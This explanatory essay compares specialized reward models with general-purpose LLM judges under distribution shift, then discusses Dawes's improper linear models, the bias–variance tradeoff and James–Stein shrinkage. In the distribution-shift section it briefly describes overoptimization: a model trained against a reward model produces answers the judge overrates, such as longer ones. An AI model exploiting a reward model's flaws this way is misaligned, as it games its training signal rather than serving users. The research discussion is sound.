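# Why specialized reward models can lose to general-purpose judges under distribution shift

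## Reward models, general judges and distribution shift

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers, usually so that developers can train another model to earn high scores. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the technique into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This last step produces far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

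A general-purpose language model can do the same job with no training on those preferences. Developers give it a prompt, two candidate answers and written instructions, and it returns a verdict. A model used this way is a general judge. A reward model fitted to one narrow set of preferences often ranks answers more accurately than a general judge when the answers resemble those in that set, but it can be less accurate when they don't.

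### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Labellers typically see a conversation with two possible replies and rate them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. Lambert points out that "chosen" is only a relative label, since both answers may be wrong and the chosen one just less so.

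Programs and language models can also label preferences. For a math problem, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Many teams use language models as labellers because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs a dollar or more from a human, sometimes over ten, and less than a cent from a language model. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but not very biased, while machine labels have little noise and more bias.

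To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

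Training looks for scores that make the recorded preferences probable. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores two points lower, so mistakes dominate the early part of training. But the loss never quite reaches zero, and anything that raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's lowers it further, whether that is accuracy or merely length.

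*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. It assumes that each answer has a single true value, and that an annotator comparing two answers adds a personal bias to the value of each and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is assumed to follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, lasting disagreements of taste between groups of people count as noise around one true value.

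Reward models are also trained on sparse data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with a public leaderboard on which people voted between chatbots. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a score for each one directly. In a preference dataset, each answer typically appears in one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores reliably takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, which also lets it score answers nobody has compared. Its accuracy on those answers depends on whether the features that predicted preference in the training pairs still predict it.

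The features come from a language model, which turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. Its final layer normally uses these numbers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with one that has a single output, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers at the last token of the answer. The new layer's weights start out random and are adjusted during training, usually along with the rest of the language model. Lambert reports that most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, which means learning patterns that occur in the training sample only by chance.

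### Prompted judges, trained judges and the cases in between

A general judge needs no new layer or weights. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Under this prompt, the model must act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must not favor an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. It must also give a short explanation and a final verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) is more open because the model must first propose criteria suited to the question and give each a weight. With either prompt, a developer can change the standard by editing the instructions.

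Some language models fall between the prompted judge and the scalar reward model because they are trained on judgments but still give their verdict as text. People call them fine-tuned judges when their main purpose is evaluation and generative reward models when it is training. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) built several from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Generative Reward Models*. One version learned to output the label of the preferred answer directly, while another wrote out its reasoning first. To train the second version, the researchers sampled many lines of reasoning about each pair of answers and trained the model to favor those that ended in the recorded preference over those that did not.

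Training can change which answer a judge prefers. In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names two and the other names three. The untrained Llama model, prompted as a general judge, picked the longer answer for its detail. The trained version picked the shorter one because the user had asked for two.

"Specialized" and "general" describe a judge's training data, while "scalar" and "generative" describe its output. The literature often conflates these distinctions. Lambert covers both generative reward modeling and the use of prompted language models as judges under one heading. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models into three families, which mixes differences in training with differences in output. A generative reward model trained only on one company's preferences is just as specialized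 as a scalar model trained on the same pairs.

A test that compares a scalar reward model with a prompted judge changes both the training data and the form of output, so a difference in accuracy could come from either. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) varied only the form of output, training a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data. The scalar model was more accurate on new examples from the same source, but the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark drawn from other sources. Both models were specialized judges, so specialization alone cannot explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the scalar model overfits more easily because its training signal is more direct, though they call the result preliminary.

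A reward model's numerical score is not necessarily its weak point. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an evaluation, then fed it to a scalar output layer. This hybrid outperformed ordinary scalar and generative reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Because its final output was still a number, the written reasoning probably accounts for much of the gain.

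"General" is a relative term too. Lambert notes that the leading language models receive extensive training as judges, since AI companies and their customers use them that way. Such a model is a general judge in the sense that it has not been trained on the preference data in question.

### How the cases can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a judge was trained on and the cases it is used on. Cases from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. A preference dataset has a particular range of prompts, a particular set of models that wrote the answers, and a particular standard for choosing between them, and each of these can change after training.

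The most familiar kind of distribution shift is a change of prompts. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes reward models trained on general chat and tested on math and code. It also includes a milder shift, in which GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. Even new questions of a familiar type can lower accuracy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on olympiad-style math problems. Nearly all were less accurate on unseen problems than on new answers to problems seen in training.

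Distribution shift can also occur when the prompts stay the same but new models write the answers. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B. On the math problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers. Judges trained on the newer answers also lost accuracy, with one exception, on the older ones. They should have gained accuracy if the only cause were that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Their losses were smaller, though, so difficulty may still explain part of the drop.

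In other cases, the prompt and the answers stay the same but the standard of quality changes. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, which should be brief, and a research assistant, which should go into detail. The same two answers may deserve opposite rankings for these two products. If so, a scalar reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the answer will be wrong for one of them, because it ranks the answers the same way for both. It has a better chance if the prompt makes the standard clear. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with requests such as a definition of armed robbery, where one version asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A general judge can be given the standard in its instructions, though it may still apply it badly.

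Training a language model against a judge also causes distribution shift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a language model in reinforcement learning gradually produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A new model release also brings unfamiliar answers, but its developers did not select them for high scores from this judge. Reinforcement learning favors answers that the judge scores highly, so answers that it overrates become more common. Training past the point where higher scores mean better answers is called overoptimization.

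These changes often happen together. A company that launches a coding assistant may have new prompts, a new model and new criteria for a good answer in the same week. Many out-of-distribution benchmarks also change several things at once, so a low score on one rarely shows which change caused it.

### What counts as losing

A specialized judge can lose a lot of accuracy under distribution shift and still be the better choice. The main measure in Singh and colleagues' study is a judge's accuracy on newer models' answers minus its accuracy on older models' answers. This measures how much a judge's accuracy drops, not how accurate it is compared with other judges. Suppose a specialized judge falls from 90% to 78% under the shift, while a general judge falls from 75% to 73%. The specialized judge has lost twelve points and the general judge only two, but the specialized judge is still more accurate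 by five points.

A crossover is a stricter condition: the specialized judge is ahead in-distribution and behind out-of-distribution. The following figures, also invented, show one.

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized judge | 90% | 60% |
| General judge | 75% | 73% |

Which judge is more accurate overall depends on s, the share of cases that have shifted. The specialized judge's overall accuracy, in percent, is 90 − 30s, and the general judge's is 75 − 2s. The two are equal when s = 15/28, or about 54%, and above that share the general judge is more accurate. If half the cases have shifted, the specialized judge still leads by 75% to 74%, even though it trails by thirteen points on the shifted cases.

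For any crossover, the break-even share of shifted cases is a / (a + b), where a is the specialized judge's lead in-distribution and b is the general judge's lead out-of-distribution. This formula assumes all mistakes are equally harmful. If mistakes on shifted cases were twice as harmful, the break-even share in the example would fall to 15/41, or about 37%. A developer who doesn't know the share of shifted cases can't tell which judge to use from the two accuracy columns alone.

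The thesis to be tested is that training on narrow preferences can produce a crossover, and for identifiable reasons. The thesis is about whether crossovers can happen, not how often they do, so a specialized judge that keeps its lead on unfamiliar cases does not refute it. Evidence for the thesis would be much weaker if every apparent crossover had another explanation. The obvious one is size, since a general judge is often a much larger model than the reward model it beats. Comparisons that start both judges from the same language model are therefore the strongest evidence.

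## Dawes and the improper linear model

Psychologists were comparing fitted formulas with human judgment decades before anyone trained a reward model. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed roughly twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The formulas won or tied every time. Researchers had expected them to set a floor that experienced clinicians would rise above, but "the floor was a ceiling," as Dawes (1972) wrote in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

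The clinicians in these studies could use only the information available to the formulas, such as test scores, and not their impressions from meeting the patient. Meehl's result is therefore about how well people combine information, not how well they gather it.

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, later showed that a formula could beat the experts even if it gave every predictor the same weight instead of fitting the weights to the outcomes. In some cases, equal weights also beat fitted ones. The best-known account is Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

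### Proper and improper models

A linear model predicts an outcome with a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k, where each x is a predictor and each w is its weight. Predictors usually need standardizing first, which means subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a test score in the hundreds would dominate the sum over a grade average between 3 and 4.

In a proper linear model, a statistical procedure chooses the weights that best predict the outcome. Ordinary regression, which minimizes the squared error on the data at hand, is the standard example. In an improper linear model, the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition, random numbers or an expert's habits. The simplest choice is unit weights, which give each standardized predictor a weight of +1 or −1, depending on whether the researcher believes its relationship with the outcome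 is positive or negative.

Improper models can be very crude. When a physician challenged Dawes to predict how well the physician and his wife got along, Dawes thought of subtracting a couple's rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. A colleague already had suitable data on 42 couples. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

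### Five studies

Dawes's main evidence is a table of five studies, which he had presented in 1972 and summarized with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. In two others, 80 students at the University of Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students from ten measures. In the fourth, the admissions committee judged Oregon's own graduate students, whom the faculty later rated. The predictors were a graduate entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. In the fifth, a laboratory experiment, people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses by a formula based on size, shape and grayness.

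Each entry below is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The first three columns of figures are averages over many judges or models.

| Prediction | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
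| Illinois grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The judges were the least accurate, except on the ellipses, where they tied with random weights. A model of the judge is a regression fitted to a person's predictions instead of the real outcomes, and it was more accurate than the person in every row. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan fixed the sign of each predictor's weight in advance and drew its size at random, ten thousand times per study. On average, the random weights were about as accurate as the models of the judges.

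Equal weights beat all three. Their lead over the average random model is guaranteed by arithmetic. Suppose M standardized predictions have correlations r₁, …, r_M with the outcome, all positive, and an average correlation r̄ with one another. The correlation of their sum with the outcome is

(r₁ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄).

The denominator cannot exceed M, so the sum does at least as well as the individual predictions do on average. Averaging thousands of random models produces nearly equal weights, so equal weights must outperform the typical random model. There is no such guarantee that they will outperform regression.

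Cross-validation means fitting the weights on some cases and testing them on others. Regression weights fitted to half of the Oregon students reached a correlation of .38, while equal weights reached .48. In the last column, the weights were fitted and tested on the same cases, which gives the highest correlation any linear model could reach on those data. For the Oregon students it was .54, and the drop to .38 shows how much of the apparent fit disappeared on new students.

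Regression clearly won one comparison, the prediction of neurosis or psychosis, where it reached .46 against .34 for equal weights and lost nothing on cross-validation. That study also had by far the most data, with 861 patients for eleven predictors, or 78 per predictor. The Illinois study had nine students per predictor. Dawes's 1972 paper attributes regression's defeats, which it calls an "anomalous result," to this shortage of data.

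The table has five rows but only three separate comparisons of equal weights with regression, so it supports equal weights less strongly than five separate comparisons would. The two Illinois rows use the same 90 students and outcomes, and the ellipse study has no cross-validated figure. Equal weights won two of the three comparisons, one of them by only .60 to .57.

The admissions committee's correlation of .19 is also uncertain. Because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years, Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. With so few students, a rough 95% interval runs from −.24 to .56, which includes the .48 that equal weights achieved. The committee had also admitted all of these students, partly because of the ratings being tested, and such selection narrows the range of ratings and tends to lower their correlation with later success. The other studies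 are stronger evidence against expert judgment. No judge in either group beat equal weights at predicting Illinois grades, and only 5 of the 29 clinicians beat them at diagnosis.

None of these comparisons involves distribution shift, since cross-validation tests a model on new cases from the same source. Dawes considered the objection that the results might differ for other outcomes or longer time spans. He replied that critics had failed to produce an example in 25 years. That was a fair answer to people defending clinical intuition, but it doesn't show how fitted weights perform when the cases change.

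### Models of the judge

Dawes called replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping", a term that now usually refers to an unrelated statistical method based on resampling. For all 80 Illinois judges, the model predicted grades better than the person it imitated. Models also outperformed 40 of the 41 Oregon judges and 26 of the 29 clinicians they imitated.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 firms in a set of 60 that would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% correctly on average, and the models of their judgments 72%. Lewis Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, and 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

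In 1971 Dawes explained bootstrapping as a way of distilling expertise. A judge might weigh aptitude and motivation sensibly but be thrown off by a headache, boredom or an unusually strong previous applicant. A model of the judge would keep the sensible weights and drop the noise.

Dawes tested this explanation with random weights. A random model is just as consistent as a model of the judge, but it contains none of the judge's opinions about which predictors matter most. If the judges' weights reflected real expertise, their models should have clearly beaten the random ones, but they did so only on the ellipses. "I was wrong," Dawes wrote in 1972. Most of the gain came from consistently applying any formula with sensible signs.

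Dawes instead proposed that an expert's weights are close enough to the best ones to give nearly the same predictions. This fits the Oregon ratings badly, because the model of the committee reached a correlation of only .25, compared with .54 for the best weights and an average of .39 for random weights.

### Choosing predictors and adding them up

Dawes thought people were good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they found. One of his examples is a study in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

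A linear model also needs each predictor to have what Dawes calls a conditionally monotone relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value of the predictor goes with a higher outcome whatever the values of the other predictors. The relationship need not be a straight line. A higher exam score, for instance, should count in an applicant's favor whether their grades are good or bad. If it counted against some applicants, neither a positive nor a negative weight would be right for every applicant.

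Where no outcome data exist, an improper model may be the only formula available. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and ballistics experts how each bullet performed. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The city adopted the bullet that scored best, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury. Equal weights were only partly responsible for this result, because only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any positive weights would have picked one of those eight.

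An improper model with no outcome data also has no protection against badly chosen predictors. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, gives the example of two measures that correlate at .707. If they share only the quality of interest, each correlates with it at .84, and their sum at about .91. But the two may correlate because they share something irrelevant, as scores on two intelligence tests might both depend on skill at reading instructions. In the worst case, neither measure is related to the quality of interest, and adding them does not help.

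### The flat optimum and Wainer's theorem

Equal weights can do well only if predictions are not very sensitive to the exact weights. Dawes describes the best weights as lying on a "flat maximum", like the top of a broad hill. If predictors X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80, even though they give more weight to different predictors. If X and Y have a correlation of .5, the correlation between the sums rises to .93. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general version in 1938, for large numbers of positively correlated predictors. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables Does Not Matter* (1998) applies Wilks's theorem to personnel selection and similar choices, where only the ranking counts.

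Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to calculate how much accuracy equal weights give up. Let all variables be standardized, let β_i be the best weight for predictor i, and let a_i be the weight actually used. The best prediction leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every predictor, so using the wrong weights simply adds the variance of the difference between the two predictions. As a share of the outcome's variance, the loss is

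loss = Σ_i Σ_j (β_i − a_i)(β_j − a_j) r_ij,

where r_ij is the correlation between predictors i and j. With a single predictor this is just (β − a)². If the best weight is .9, any weight from .8 to 1.0 costs at most .01, or 1% of the variance.

Wainer then supposed that there are k uncorrelated predictors, that each best weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between .25 and .75, and that the forecaster uses .5 for all of them. The expected loss per predictor is the average squared distance from .5, which is the variance of a uniform distribution of width ½:

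(½)² / 12 = 1/48.

For k predictors the expected loss is therefore k/48. Wainer printed k/96, half the correct value, because he added up the squared distances across the interval without dividing by its width of ½. He made the same mistake in his warm-up example of weights between .8 and 1.0, where he gives an average loss of .00067 instead of .0033. With three predictors, the expected loss is 6.25% of the outcome's variance, compared with about 3% under Wainer's formula.

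Wainer also claimed that the loss is considerably smaller when the predictors are correlated, but his assumptions do not imply this. If the errors β_i − .5 are independent and average zero, every term that multiplies two different errors also averages zero, whatever the correlation r_ij, so the expected loss stays at k/48. The loss does fall, however, relative to the variance the best weights explain, because positively correlated predictors with positive weights explain more. For two predictors, the expected relative loss is 1/13 if they are uncorrelated and 1/19 if their correlation is .5.

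A more serious problem is that the theorem covers very few cases. With uncorrelated predictors, the squared best weights add up to the share of variance explained, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Weights spread evenly between .25 and .75 have an average square of 13/48, or about .27. Three such predictors explain 81% of the variance, and four would explain 108%. Rozeboom (1979) proves in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* that Wainer's premises allow at most three predictors.

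Wainer says that the result holds for any interval of width .5. Moving the interval to run from 0 to .5 allows more predictors, and the expected loss is still k/48. But each predictor now explains only 1/12 of the variance on average, so equal weights lose a quarter of the variance that the best weights would explain, more than three times the proportion lost with the previous interval.

Other psychologists soon noticed the problems. According to Connolly, James Laughlin showed in 1978 that Wainer had understated the loss by a factor of two, and Robert Pruzek and Brian Frederick showed that the theorem was much less general than he had claimed. Wainer replied the same year and, in Connolly's words, remained "essentially unmoved."

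Rozeboom offered a better measure, the squared correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best-weighted sum. This is the share of the explained variance that equal weights keep. For typical patterns of weights it is approximately

share kept ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α)).

Here v is the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, so it measures how unequal the weights are. α is a standard index of the internal consistency of a set of predictors, and it approaches 1 as the number of positively correlated predictors grows. Twenty standardized predictors with an average correlation of .2 have an α of .83. If v² is also .5, equal weights keep about 92% of the explained variance.

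The approximation can fail when the predictors form separate groups. Suppose half of them are math tests and half are verbal tests, and the outcome depends mainly on math. Equal weights then give the verbal tests far too much influence, however many tests there are. In an unfavorable case such as this, with the same v², the share kept could fall to about 80%. Rozeboom still accepted a milder version of Wainer's thesis, that rounding sensible weights to a few whole numbers rarely matters.

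### When fitted weights win

The flat optimum explains why equal weights lose little, but not why they sometimes beat regression. Regression has to estimate its weights from a sample, and when the sample is small, the variance of those estimates can do more harm than the bias of equal weights. Dawes's rule of thumb, based largely on computer simulations from the early 1970s, is that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better on new cases. The results in his table roughly fit this rule. Regression did better with 78 patients per predictor and slightly worse with nine students per predictor. The Oregon ratings are borderline, with about 18 students per predictor (half of 111 students, with three predictors), yet equal weights did clearly better.

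Wainer thought sample size hardly mattered. He argued that equal weights cannot overfit a sample or be distorted by a few extreme cases, so their performance relative to fitted weights can only improve when both are applied to new data. But fitted weights may do so much better on the original sample that they still predict better on new data. Wainer's method also depends partly on the data. He suggests first running a regression to find and drop predictors with small weights or to correct signs, and a small sample can mislead a forecaster about those choices too.

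Dropping weak predictors matters more for equal weights than for regression, which can give a nearly useless predictor a weight near zero. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity*, a study of personnel selection, shows that adding a second predictor with unit weights can give worse predictions than the first predictor alone. If the two have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and ρ with each other, this happens whenever

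r₂ < r₁(√(2(1 + ρ)) − 1).

When two standardized predictors are uncorrelated and given equal weight, adding the second makes the sum less accurate than the first alone if the second's correlation with the outcome is below about 41% of the first's. If the predictors correlate at .5 with each other, the threshold rises to 73%, so a predictor that correlates fairly well with the outcome can still make the sum worse.

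Three decades after the first table, Dana and Dawes (2004) ran a much larger comparison in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*. They drew small samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived weights from each sample, and tested them on the full dataset. Besides equal weights, they tried correlation weights, which weight each predictor by its correlation with the outcome and ignore overlap between predictors. They concluded that social scientists should almost never use regression weights for prediction. The exceptions were cases with extremely small error or more than 100 observations per predictor, according to the passage quoted in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018).

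That threshold is at least five times Dawes's earlier one, and the neurosis study does not fit it. Regression won there by .12 with fewer than 100 patients per predictor, and the correlation was only .46, so the error was not extremely small. This is a reason to doubt the word "never", although one study can't refute a claim about what usually happens.

Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partially replicated Dana and Dawes's simulations and reached nearly the opposite recommendation. When he restricted the simulated data to values he considered very plausible for the social sciences, the performance of equal and correlation weights changed markedly. He advises researchers to keep using ordinary regression except in the very rare case where they have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

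The disagreement is mostly about which datasets are typical. A simulation will favor equal weights if it includes many outcomes whose best weights are nearly equal, and regression if the best weights are very unequal and there is enough data. The number of observations per predictor isn't enough to predict which method will win, because even with the same sample size and noise, the result depends on how far the best weights are from equal.

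## Bias, variance and shrinkage

Statisticians can split prediction error into noise, squared bias and variance to weigh the amount of data against how unequal the best weights are. The split explains how weights that ignore the data can predict better than weights fitted to it, even without distribution shift.

### Three parts of prediction error

Imagine drawing many samples from one source and fitting the same kind of model to each. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict from the available predictors. Bias is the gap between the average of the fitted models and the true relationship. Variance measures how much the fitted models differ from sample to sample. For squared error, the parts simply add up:

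expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) illustrate this in *Homo Heuristicus* with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 observations. Polynomials of higher degree can have more bends, so they matched the samples more closely, but a polynomial of degree 4 predicted new observations best.

They then invented a location whose true temperature curve had degree 3, which let them measure bias and variance separately. A degree-2 curve can't match the true one, no matter how much data there is, while a degree-10 curve can. With 30 noisy observations, the degree-2 curve still predicted better, because the degree-10 curve, though unbiased, changed too much from one sample to the next.

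Equal weights are an extreme case of the same tradeoff. They don't depend on the sample, so they have no variance, and all their avoidable error is bias. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme when the true relationship is linear, because it is then unbiased and its only avoidable error is variance.

### When fixed weights win

Suppose the relationship is linear, with p predictors and noise variance s², and a forecaster fits the weights to n cases. Each fitted weight adds about s²/n to the expected squared error, so together they cost about

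V = s²p/n.

Fixed weights add an error B, their squared bias, which is the loss Wainer tried to calculate. More data reduces V but not B. Fixed weights win when B is less than V, or equivalently when the number of cases per predictor, n/p, is less than s²/B.

If an outcome has a variance of 1, ten predictors and a noise variance of .6, the best possible weights explain 40% of the variance. If B is .08, the fixed weights explain 32%. With 50 cases, V is .6 × 10/50 = .12, so fitted weights explain 28% on new cases, less than the fixed weights. With 200 cases, V falls to .03, and fitted weights explain 37%. Fixed and fitted weights perform equally well at 75 cases, or 7.5 per predictor.

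The formula for V is an approximation that makes regression look a little too good in small samples. If the predictors follow a normal distribution, the expected added error on new cases is closer to s²p/(n − p − 1), which is .15 instead of .12 for 50 cases.

A rule of thumb about sample size implies a value for B. Dawes's threshold of 15 to 20 observations per predictor is right if B is between s²/20 and s²/15, or .03 to .04 with noise of .6. Dana and Dawes's threshold of 100 would require a B of only .006. In Dawes's neurosis study, equal weights explained about 12% of the variance and the best weights 21%, so B was roughly .10. With 78 patients per predictor, V was only about .01, and regression clearly outperformed equal weights.

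Davis-Stober (2011), in *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares*, derives the exact region of true weights in which a particular choice of fixed weights outperforms regression, given the sample size, error variance and predictability of the outcome. The paper also gives tight bounds on the proportion of possible true weights that fall inside this region.

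Such a region is simplest when the predictors are uncorrelated and the forecaster fixes the overall scale of the weights as well as their ratios. B is then the squared distance between the fixed weights and the true ones, and the region is a ball of radius √V around the fixed weights. Going from 50 to 200 cases halves the radius. With ten predictors, that shrinks the ball's volume by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, so when the forecaster has plenty of data, fixed weights win only if they are very close to the true ones.

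### Mixing fixed and fitted weights

A forecaster can also combine the two, putting a share w on the fitted weights and 1 − w on the fixed ones. The errors in the fitted weights average out to zero over many samples, so on average they neither add to the bias of the fixed weights nor cancel it. The expected cost of the mixture is therefore

w²V + (1 − w)²B.

This is smallest when w = B/(B + V), where it equals BV/(B + V), which is always less than both B and V. The table shows the errors for the same ten predictors, leaving out the noise of .6, which affects every method equally.

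| Cases | Fitted weights (V) | Fixed weights (B) | Best share on fitted weights | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .120 | .080 | .40 | .048 |
| 75 | .080 | .080 | .50 | .040 |
| 200 | .030 | .080 | .73 | .022 |
| 1,000 | .006 | .080 | .93 | .0056 |

B depends on the true weights, which the forecaster doesn't know, but the share need not be exactly right. With 50 cases, any share between 0 and .8 on the fitted weights beats both pure methods. An even split beats both whenever neither B nor V is more than three times the other.

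Pulling fitted estimates toward a fixed target in this way is called shrinkage. The usual target, zero for every weight, is often a poor one. In the example, it has a B of .40 because it explains none of the variance that the predictors could explain. The best mixture for 50 cases would then have an excess error of .092, almost twice as much as with equal weights as the target. If the forecaster only needs a ranking, shrinking every weight toward zero by the same proportion doesn't help, because it multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the order unchanged.

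### The James–Stein theorem

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that estimates the right amount of shrinkage from the data. Its expected total error is always lower than that of the unshrunk estimates. According to *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023), the word "always" shocked statisticians because two centuries of theory had relied on unshrunk estimates.

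The theorem concerns k unknown means, θ₁, …, θ_k, where k is at least three. There is one observation X_i of each mean. The observations are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The statistician picks a target t_i for each mean, which can be any initial guess, and calculates S, the sum of the squared distances (X_i − t_i)². The James–Stein estimate of θ_i is

t_i + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(X_i − t_i).

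Using each observation as its own estimate gives an expected total squared error of k. The James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total, whatever the true means are. If D is the sum of the squared distances between the true means and their targets, the expected total is at most

k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + D).

With a perfect target, this is 2. There must be at least three means because with two, k − 2 is zero and the formula produces no shrinkage. If S is smaller than k − 2, the estimates overshoot the target, and stopping them at the target lowers the error further.

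Estimating the amount of shrinkage protects against a bad target. If the target is far from the true means, the observations will usually be far from it too, so S will be large. The factor in front of (X_i − t_i) is then close to 1, and the estimates stay near the observations. A rule with a fixed amount of shrinkage lacks this protection, as these expected total errors for ten means show.

| Squared distance from target to truth (D) | Observations only | Target only | Half of each | James–Stein (at most) |
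|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 252.5 | 9.9 |

James–Stein is guaranteed only to beat the observations. Using the target alone does better if the target happens to be perfect, and an even split between the target and the observations does better if half is exactly the right amount of shrinkage. But the error of both fixed rules grows without limit as the target gets worse. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) makes a similar comparison with Bayesian estimation. With a moderate or large number of means, James–Stein is nearly as good as a rule that starts from the correct amount of shrinkage, and it avoids the "gross errors" that a wrong assumption about that amount can cause.

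James–Stein can shrink regression weights as well as means. When predictors are standardized and uncorrelated, the fitted weights are independent estimates of the true weights, each with variance s²/n. For the ten predictors above, with the fixed weights as the target and a known noise variance, James–Stein loses at most .068 with 50 cases. That is more than the .048 loss of the best mixture, which requires knowing B, but less than the loss from using fixed weights or regression alone. With 200 cases, it loses at most .024, compared with .030 for regression.

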